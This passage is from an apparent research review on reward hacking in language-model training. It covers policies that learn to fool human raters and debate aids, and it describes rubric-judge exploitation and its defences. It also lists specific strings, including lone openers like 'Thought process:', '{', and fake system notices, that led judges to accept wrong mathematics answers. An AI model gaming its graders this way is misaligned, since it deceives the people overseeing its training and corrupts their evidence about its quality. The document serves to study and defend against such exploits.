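The programming result is the most reliable, because its faults are milder and its reward resembles what raters actually did. The question-answering results still show that a policy can learn from a reward model to fool people it never trained on, provided it has little chance of being right. That condition may be a bug in an experiment on short reading questions, but it could also arise on tasks that are too hard for the policy. These results are poor evidence for what happens when the policy can learn the task, and the repaired run suggests that it may then do so.

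Other work has also found that training can increase both approval and misleading text. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper, compared models before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80 per cent. Empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements) also became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark. These measures count misleading language in the answers, not how many readers came to believe something false.

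### What a decisive repeat would need

A repeat would have to give the policy and the reward model all the information they need to be right. Raters with a fixed time limit would have to supply the reward, so that its weaknesses come from real human behaviour. The repeat should vary the starting model, the prompts and access to the story separately, with several training runs for each combination, and keep the control trained on the true objective. People would also have to grade the results, because neither reward nor accuracy measures whether the remaining mistakes have become more convincing.

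Such an experiment would need many more questions than the 250 per dataset that Wen and colleagues used. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 45 to 55 per cent, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, requires about 390 wrong answers from each policy. A policy with 72 per cent accuracy gives that many wrong answers on about 1,400 questions. The total is higher if the comparison is limited to questions that both policies get wrong.

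Even a clear rise in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, would not prove that training had left raters worse off. Suppose a policy is right half the time and raters approve 41 per cent of its wrong answers. In every hundred answers, they approve about 20 wrong ones. If training raises the policy's accuracy to 72 per cent and the false positive rate to 65 per cent, they approve about 18. Raters would be much less likely to catch any given mistake, but they would approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall. A repeat of the experiment should therefore report both the false positive rate and the total number of wrong answers that raters approve.

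### Debate as help for raters

If raters can't check an answer alone, another model might help them. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a rater decides which is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenter assigned, right or wrong. Consultancy is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the rater sees only the policy's own case.

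Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on QuALITY, where the advocates could read the story but the human or model judges could not. They collected 6,476 human judgements, and both human and language-model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They also made the advocates more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. Stronger optimisation lowered judges' accuracy under consultancy and raised it under debate.

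Khan and colleagues suggest that the decline under consultancy happens because models that have been through RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which leaves optimisation more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers. This resembles what Wen and colleagues found with a single policy arguing for its own answer. In debate, an opponent who is also improving can point out the weaknesses in those arguments. Khan and colleagues regard their result as only weak evidence that debate would favour the truth between ideal debaters. They also obtained it by selecting among arguments, not by training.

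Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage that many tasks don't offer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In early tests, short debates did not improve accuracy on QuALITY. When the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. One 2026 study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

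Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment without hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair over three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

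People who read a debate on their statement improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Comparing these changes overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. It finished about nine points above the consultancy group and less than eight above guessing. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but these raters were still unreliable.

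Combining raters helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had each read the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and weighting votes by confidence raised it to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Individual verdicts were correct 61.3 per cent of the time overall and 75 per cent of the time when given with at least 85 per cent confidence, but only about a quarter met that threshold. A developer could train on only the confident verdicts, but the earlier results suggest this is risky, because on QuALITY the trained policies led raters to approve more wrong answers with full confidence.

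The benefit did not carry over reliably to language-model judges. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72 to 48 per cent for a small Gemma 3 model. By contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that models did better than people at judging claims about COVID-19. With debate, people reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, and models prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent. Neither study supports a general rule about whether people or models gain more.

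### Consultation and written critiques

Simply letting raters consult a model is less promising. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that a person working with a model outperformed either alone on QuALITY and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether this holds in fields where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. Its second study recruited more committed participants, let them check claims online without restriction, and added a more structured form of assistance. Across the two studies, the assisted groups had no overall advantage. One likely reason, suggested by the paper's title, is that people use help to confirm what they already think.

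A written critique gives the rater something specific to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites two studies, by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques also described problems that did not exist.

Invented problems can cancel much of the benefit of critiques. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and an unaided rater approves 15 of them and rejects 7 of the 70 right ones. With critiques, the rater approves only 6 wrong answers but rejects 14 right ones. The false positive rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, but total mistakes fall only from 22 to 20. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the ratings are used. A reward based on the ratings made with critiques would discourage convincing mistakes more, but it would also penalise good answers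 that attract false criticism.

Researchers have tested few of these aids on the subtle, misleading errors that matter most here. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on such errors, but that most work on assistance has not. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, so the debaters could not learn which arguments persuade their raters. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that did train debaters, using reinforcement learning with a weaker language model as the judge. The training improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Another 2026 experiment found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on a model's feedback.

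## Training against language-model judges and rubrics

When a judge marks an answer against a rubric, developers have to combine its verdicts on the separate criteria into a single reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical scoring rule. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

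R = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of all |w|)

An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion whose fault it avoids. The total lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the rubric gives +5 for explaining when to call a doctor, +3 for explaining how to keep the child comfortable, and −2 for recommending aspirin, which is unsafe for children. An answer that gives both explanations but also recommends aspirin scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. An answer that only explains when to call a doctor gets 2 points for not recommending aspirin, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If these two answers made up a GRPO group, training would make the dangerous one more likely. The penalty would have to exceed 3 points to reverse the order.

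In this example the judge is right about every criterion, but the weights are wrong. A judge can also give credit for things the answer doesn't contain, even when the rubric is sensible. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to measure judge error and rubric faults separately.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak ones remain common. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

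Their main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they list the criteria that the training judge now credits but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three models reject the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40 per cent.

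| Domain and training judge | Agreement with panel on the starting policy's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel judged most of the policy's newly earned credit to be wrong. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same starting rate and a similar rise.

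The rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it can rise even when the number of mistakes doesn't. If 39 of every 100 new credits are wrong and the number of correct ones then drops from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39 to 65 per cent. Some new credits will also be wrong because the judge's verdicts fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. The reward curves are therefore needed to show that the policy was gaining from the errors. In the weak-judge runs, the training judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 around the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36.

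The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, graded here by GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but the figures in their table give a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

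### Three recurring judge errors

Across the four runs, the judge wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each error without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size.

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0 per cent). The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. For example, it credits "recommends a blood test and a chest X-ray" when the answer recommends only the blood test.
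- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6 per cent). The judge infers a required statement that the answer never makes, or credits a recommendation that lacks the required explanation.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4 per cent). The judge accepts a related concept, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The grading prompt already told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions alone probably won't stop judges from accepting partly met criteria.

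These counts depend on the panel being right. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the same weakness by deleting content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove all the content that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and left the required content, the judges kept 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of their credits, respectively. If GPT-5.5 did remove all the required content in the first test, both judges usually credited answers that no longer met the criterion.

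In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that varies by location. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. An answer that does ask scores no higher on this criterion, so GRPO does not favour it for asking.

### Correct grading with an incomplete rubric

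Even a better judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before this training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent without it.

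The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. On the judges' scale, a 5 for correctness means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims, so the drop in correctness is roughly one extra error per answer.

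The rubric-free prompt included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the base model's style, and some of the 78.4 per cent may come from it.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6 per cent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers grew from about 2,100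 to 5,800 characters. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, yet the rubric-free rating for safety fell slightly.

This evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more inclusion criteria tended to produce longer answers (correlation 0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect showed no such relationship, which suggests that the policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Nobody retrained the policy with more weight on avoiding faults, so this evidence can't establish that the imbalance caused the decline.

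Mahmoud and colleagues also point out that the effects were weaker on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight. The overall rating there fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02. But this was the same policy, and it had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their better balance can't explain the smaller drop. The prompts themselves must differ in some relevant way.

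By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one, at 0.95 points versus 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of the rubric-free comparisons.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

When an ordinary judge and a panel disagree, researchers can't be certain which is wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores the answer against the rubric. A second copy checks for a single irrelevant feature, and the reward goes up by 0.5 if it finds it. The features are particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout.

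Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for medical advice. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exploit took hold between steps 68 and 478, depending on the bias and the dataset. It never took hold in the other two runs, which rewarded blessing phrases in instruction following and a fixed layout in medical advice. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced these features by chance and so had little opportunity to learn that they earned the bonus.

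The harm to the policy varied with the planted bias. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words gave 44.4, and training with a bonus for blessing phrases gave 43.2, both slightly above the untrained model. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1.

Because the researchers knew the bias, they could also date the start of each exploit and test whether an automated auditor could detect the exploit and when it began. The auditor, a language-model agent, reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from the training log, but is not told which bias was planted. It compares early and late answers to form a hypothesis about the exploit, then measures how common the exploit is at different steps to narrow down when it began. Its estimates of the starting step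 were off by 20 steps on average across the six hacked runs, compared with 46 for a general coding agent running on Claude Opus. A simpler monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 checkpoints missed three of the six exploits. The auditor cost about 5 US cents per run, and the coding agent cost $1.56.

All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without any. The planted tricks also left obvious traces in the text. Wang, Hao and colleagues warn that detecting subtler exploits may require stronger outside evaluation or a human auditor.

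### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, a model can earn reward from the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30 or 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward, and changes the selection at every step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

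The fever rubric can illustrate the effect of dropout, although it has only three criteria, while the real method always keeps at least three and the medical training rubrics have about 30. Without the criterion about comfort, the answer recommending aspirin scores 0.71 and the safe answer scores 1. Without the criterion about calling a doctor, the aspirin answer scores 0.6 and the safe answer 0.4. Without the aspirin criterion, they score 1 and 0.63 respectively. Dropout makes the dangerous answer's reward less consistent, but that answer still scores higher in two of the three cases and on average.

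Yang and colleagues show that the added noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, and smallest for answers that are slightly better on many criteria. They suggest that the noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but they call this an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, gave gold-standard grades to answers to other prompts. The medical test was the hard subset of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of questions about research fields. The table shows the average gold score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600.

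| Domain and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average, and the reward on the training prompts hardly changed. But most of these figures come from a single run. For the 4B medical policy, Yang and colleagues ran 50 per cent dropout twice and got 26.2 and 23.1. The table has the higher figure, and with the lower one the gain over no dropout would vanish. Differences of three points or less may therefore be due to chance, and all of the medical differences are that small. The gains of six and seven points for the largest science policy are harder to attribute to chance.

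The differences in their tests of other settings are also small enough that repeated runs might produce them. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave 27.7, compared with 28.2 without dropout. POW3R, a method that puts more weight on criteria where answers to the same prompt differ, gave 27.0.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped half the time, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Its gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's in all six settings. The 2.8-point gain was for the 4B medical policy, where the comparison used the weaker of ordinary dropout's two runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about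 0.9.

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. Without dropout, the 8B science policy fell 21.5 points from its best score. When dropout removed half the criteria, it fell 16.4 points. The best scores were close, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better policy than training to the end with dropout, but a developer would have to know when the peak had been reached.

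### A stopping signal without a second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the policy. At each checkpoint, the policy answers 300 prompts ten times each, with the rubric included in its instructions. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If these averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

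The rubric-guided answers are a reasonable target. Even before training, the medical policy received a score of 0.75 from the panel when it could see the criteria, about twice the best score of any checkpoint in the weak-judge run without the criteria.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. With a weak judge, the gap rose and then stalled or fell, while the training judge's reward was still rising at the end. Across three policy sizes in the medical weak-judge setting, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward. The method uses no outside judge, but it requires generating 3,000 answers and scoring them twice at every checkpoint.

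The gap measures progress towards what the policy writes when it tries to satisfy the rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric omits. It kept improving until the final checkpoint in both strong-judge runs, so a developer using it to decide when to stop would have trained to the end. Yet rubric-free judges rated those policies below the base model.

### Revising the rubric

Developers can instead change the criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a research-report system whose developers keep adding negative rules during training as new kinds of reward hacking appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It proposes simulating the policy's reward hacking before training and repairing the rubric so that it catches the resulting defects. *Reinforcement Learning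 with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes a third approach and gives the judge less to do. A program checks whatever it can, such as the number of items in a list, and the judge receives only the context it needs for each remaining criterion.

Fan and Yoon revise vague criteria between stages of training. In the stent example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional guidelines no longer earns credit. They accept a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and brings the judge's verdicts closer to the reference verdicts on held-out cases. They also give more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, but limit the weights so that an optional criterion cannot outweigh an essential one.

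Their judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used, so an answer with 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content gets 0.1. Another score caps the whole reward if the answer makes unsupported claims anywhere, and a penalty for irrelevant, incoherent or padded writing removes up to half of the remaining reward.

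Policies trained with all these changes scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, than policies trained with GRPO and a fixed judge. The gain on HealthBench's hard questions, which are open-ended, was 2.5 to 3.2 points. The PubMedQA result is valuable because it doesn't depend on another model's grading, though questions with known answers are not hard to grade. The method also takes more work than dropout because it needs extra scores for every answer, a second version of each prompt with one fact changed, a small model that answers quiz questions from the policy's text, and another round of grading after each stage.

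Every revision must preserve the original requirements, so rewording can make it harder for an answer to pass a criterion it doesn't meet, but cannot add a missing criterion. Only the overall scores can penalise a fault the rubric omits, provided the judge notices it.

### How far experts have checked the reference models

When correct answers aren't known, these studies measure quality with other language models, so they can miss errors the models share, as the gold-model experiments can.

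Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel most thoroughly. Medical and scientific experts had marked whether answers to 100 prompts in each field met the grading criteria, giving roughly 3,200 verdicts per field. The researchers compared each model with the experts using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy-like scores for the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which is within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

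The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, the same as the panel, so the expert data give no reason to think the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credits that counted as exploitation in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it, but the rates are a lower bound only if those unanimous rejections are correct.

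The experts had graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, under different rubrics from those used in training. Their verdicts don't show how accurate the panel is on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. They also cover only individual criteria, and no expert checked the rubric-free preferences behind the 78.4 per cent, so the evidence that the rubrics left out something important rests on the models' judgement alone. Physicians could test that finding directly by comparing a few hundred pairs of answers from the base and trained models, without being told which was which.

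The other studies checked their judges less thoroughly. Two of the researchers who planted biases graded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the unbiased judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Yang and colleagues report no human check of their gold judge. They argue that a constant bias in that judge could not make its scores fall while the training judge's rise. But a bias against a feature that became more common during training could have that effect, and they acknowledge that their comparisons cannot rule this out. In science, for example, every answer from the undefended policy eventually ran to the length limit, so a gold judge that penalised long answers more than readers would exaggerate the decline.

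## Experiments that predict which evaluator flaw a policy will exploit

A judge can have many known flaws, but training exploits only a few of them. The simplest examples come from mathematics, where the judge compares the policy's answer with a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these responses as correct.

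They tested ten such strings on a range of judges. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" 90.9 per cent of the time and a lone colon 90.8 per cent. GPT-4o accepted the colon 24.4 per cent of the time. When the judge's prompt omitted the question and gave only the answer and reference, Qwen's average acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. On open-domain questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

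Policies don't always exploit such flaws in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a judge review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, used both as released and after fine-tuning to grade mathematics. Fine-tuning made it more accurate, but after about 450 training steps the policy learned to output "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted. No policy exploited the original judge, although in a separate test it accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned one (20.8 per cent against 10.6). Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. But the same starting model learned to fool the fine-tuned judge with strings that take no skill to write.

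### Exposure

Testing a judge on prepared strings measures how often it accepts them, but not how often the policy writes them. Training can reinforce an answer only if the policy has produced it and the judge has rewarded it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore define the *exposure* of a pattern as the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect in each training step:

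exposure = answers per step × propensity × false positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. The runs sample 256 answers a step, eight for each of 32 prompts. If 2 per cent of answers follow a pattern and the judge accepts 61 per cent of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 accepted answers a step. If only 0.5 per cent of answers follow another pattern and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those, the exposure is about 1.2. The policy is therefore predicted to exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the answers that follow the second.

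Lyu and colleagues tested this with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, using mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were right, but the policy was not trained on its verdicts. The researchers studied 14 patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish, reasoning openers, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system notices. The policy almost never wrote these unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the starting policy. A pattern could therefore be common in one version and rare in another while the judge's false positive rate for it stayed the same.

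Before each run, they recorded every pattern's exposure, using false positive rates from 471 problems and propensities from 4,000 sampled answers. Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 steps and used one of seven judges as the only source of reward. Three of these runs were controls with an unseeded policy. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of the policy's test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

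### Which flaw came first

Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In five of the 12, it had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity. Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation. On the fitted curve, exploitation takes about 88 steps at an exposure of 3.1 and about 43 steps at 6.2. No policy in these runs exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

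The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they share three seeded starting policies. The false positive rate was also good at predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher false positive rate 93.7 per cent of the time and the higher exposure 97.4 per cent of the time. Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first.

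Two of the seven judges were the ones that Huang and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems and the original on 13 per cent. The gap was much narrower in the earlier averages over many symbol strings (29.5 and 23.6 per cent). On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, which was the only run with the original judge where any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. Exposure is a better explanation than a weak policy, but nobody has measured the propensities in Huang and colleagues' runs.

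In a sharper test, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns at a time, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the false positive rate or the propensity. The table shows the first of two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
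| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Exploitation always began inside the predicted time window, but earlier than the predicted step, at 62 to 73 per cent of it. The researchers trained only starting policies for which exposure clearly favoured one pattern and discarded four for which it did not, so the test provides little evidence about cases where patterns have similar exposure.

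Four further runs simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false positive rate did so in none. Patching the most exposed flaw delayed exploitation very little. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, the policy exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

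Exposure did not predict the later switch from one pattern to the other. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less exposed pattern had the higher false positive rate, that pattern later displaced the first one, even though its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. At the start, the judge accepted about 21 per cent of the policy's answers, and it accepted both patterns more often than that. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69 per cent, but the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86 per cent of the time, so GRPO could still reinforce it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the second pattern before its higher false positive rate could give it an advantage.

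### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

In each of twelve pairs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. The untrained policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and in no pair was a flaw exploited only on the easy ones. On easy problems, the policy did not exploit some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

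The likely reason is how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly training reinforces the answer. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, giving each of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7), so an accepted answer has the advantage

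(1 − q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q)/(8q))

An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if the judge accepts one answer in eight, but 0.54 if it accepts six. An exploit that is the only accepted answer to a hard problem gets more than four times the reinforcement of one accepted alongside five correct answers. In the experiment, the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so the average advantage of an accepted answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it would still be about twice as large.

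Predicting which exploits a policy will learn also requires counting the attempts that the judge rejects. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time has an advantage of about +0.9 on hard problems, where the judge accepts 21 per cent of all answers. Its advantage is slightly below zero on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64 per cent and the policy would do as well or better by solving the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that a score including this correction separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3 per cent of the time, against 97.4 per cent for exposure. However, the hard and easy problems came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between them.

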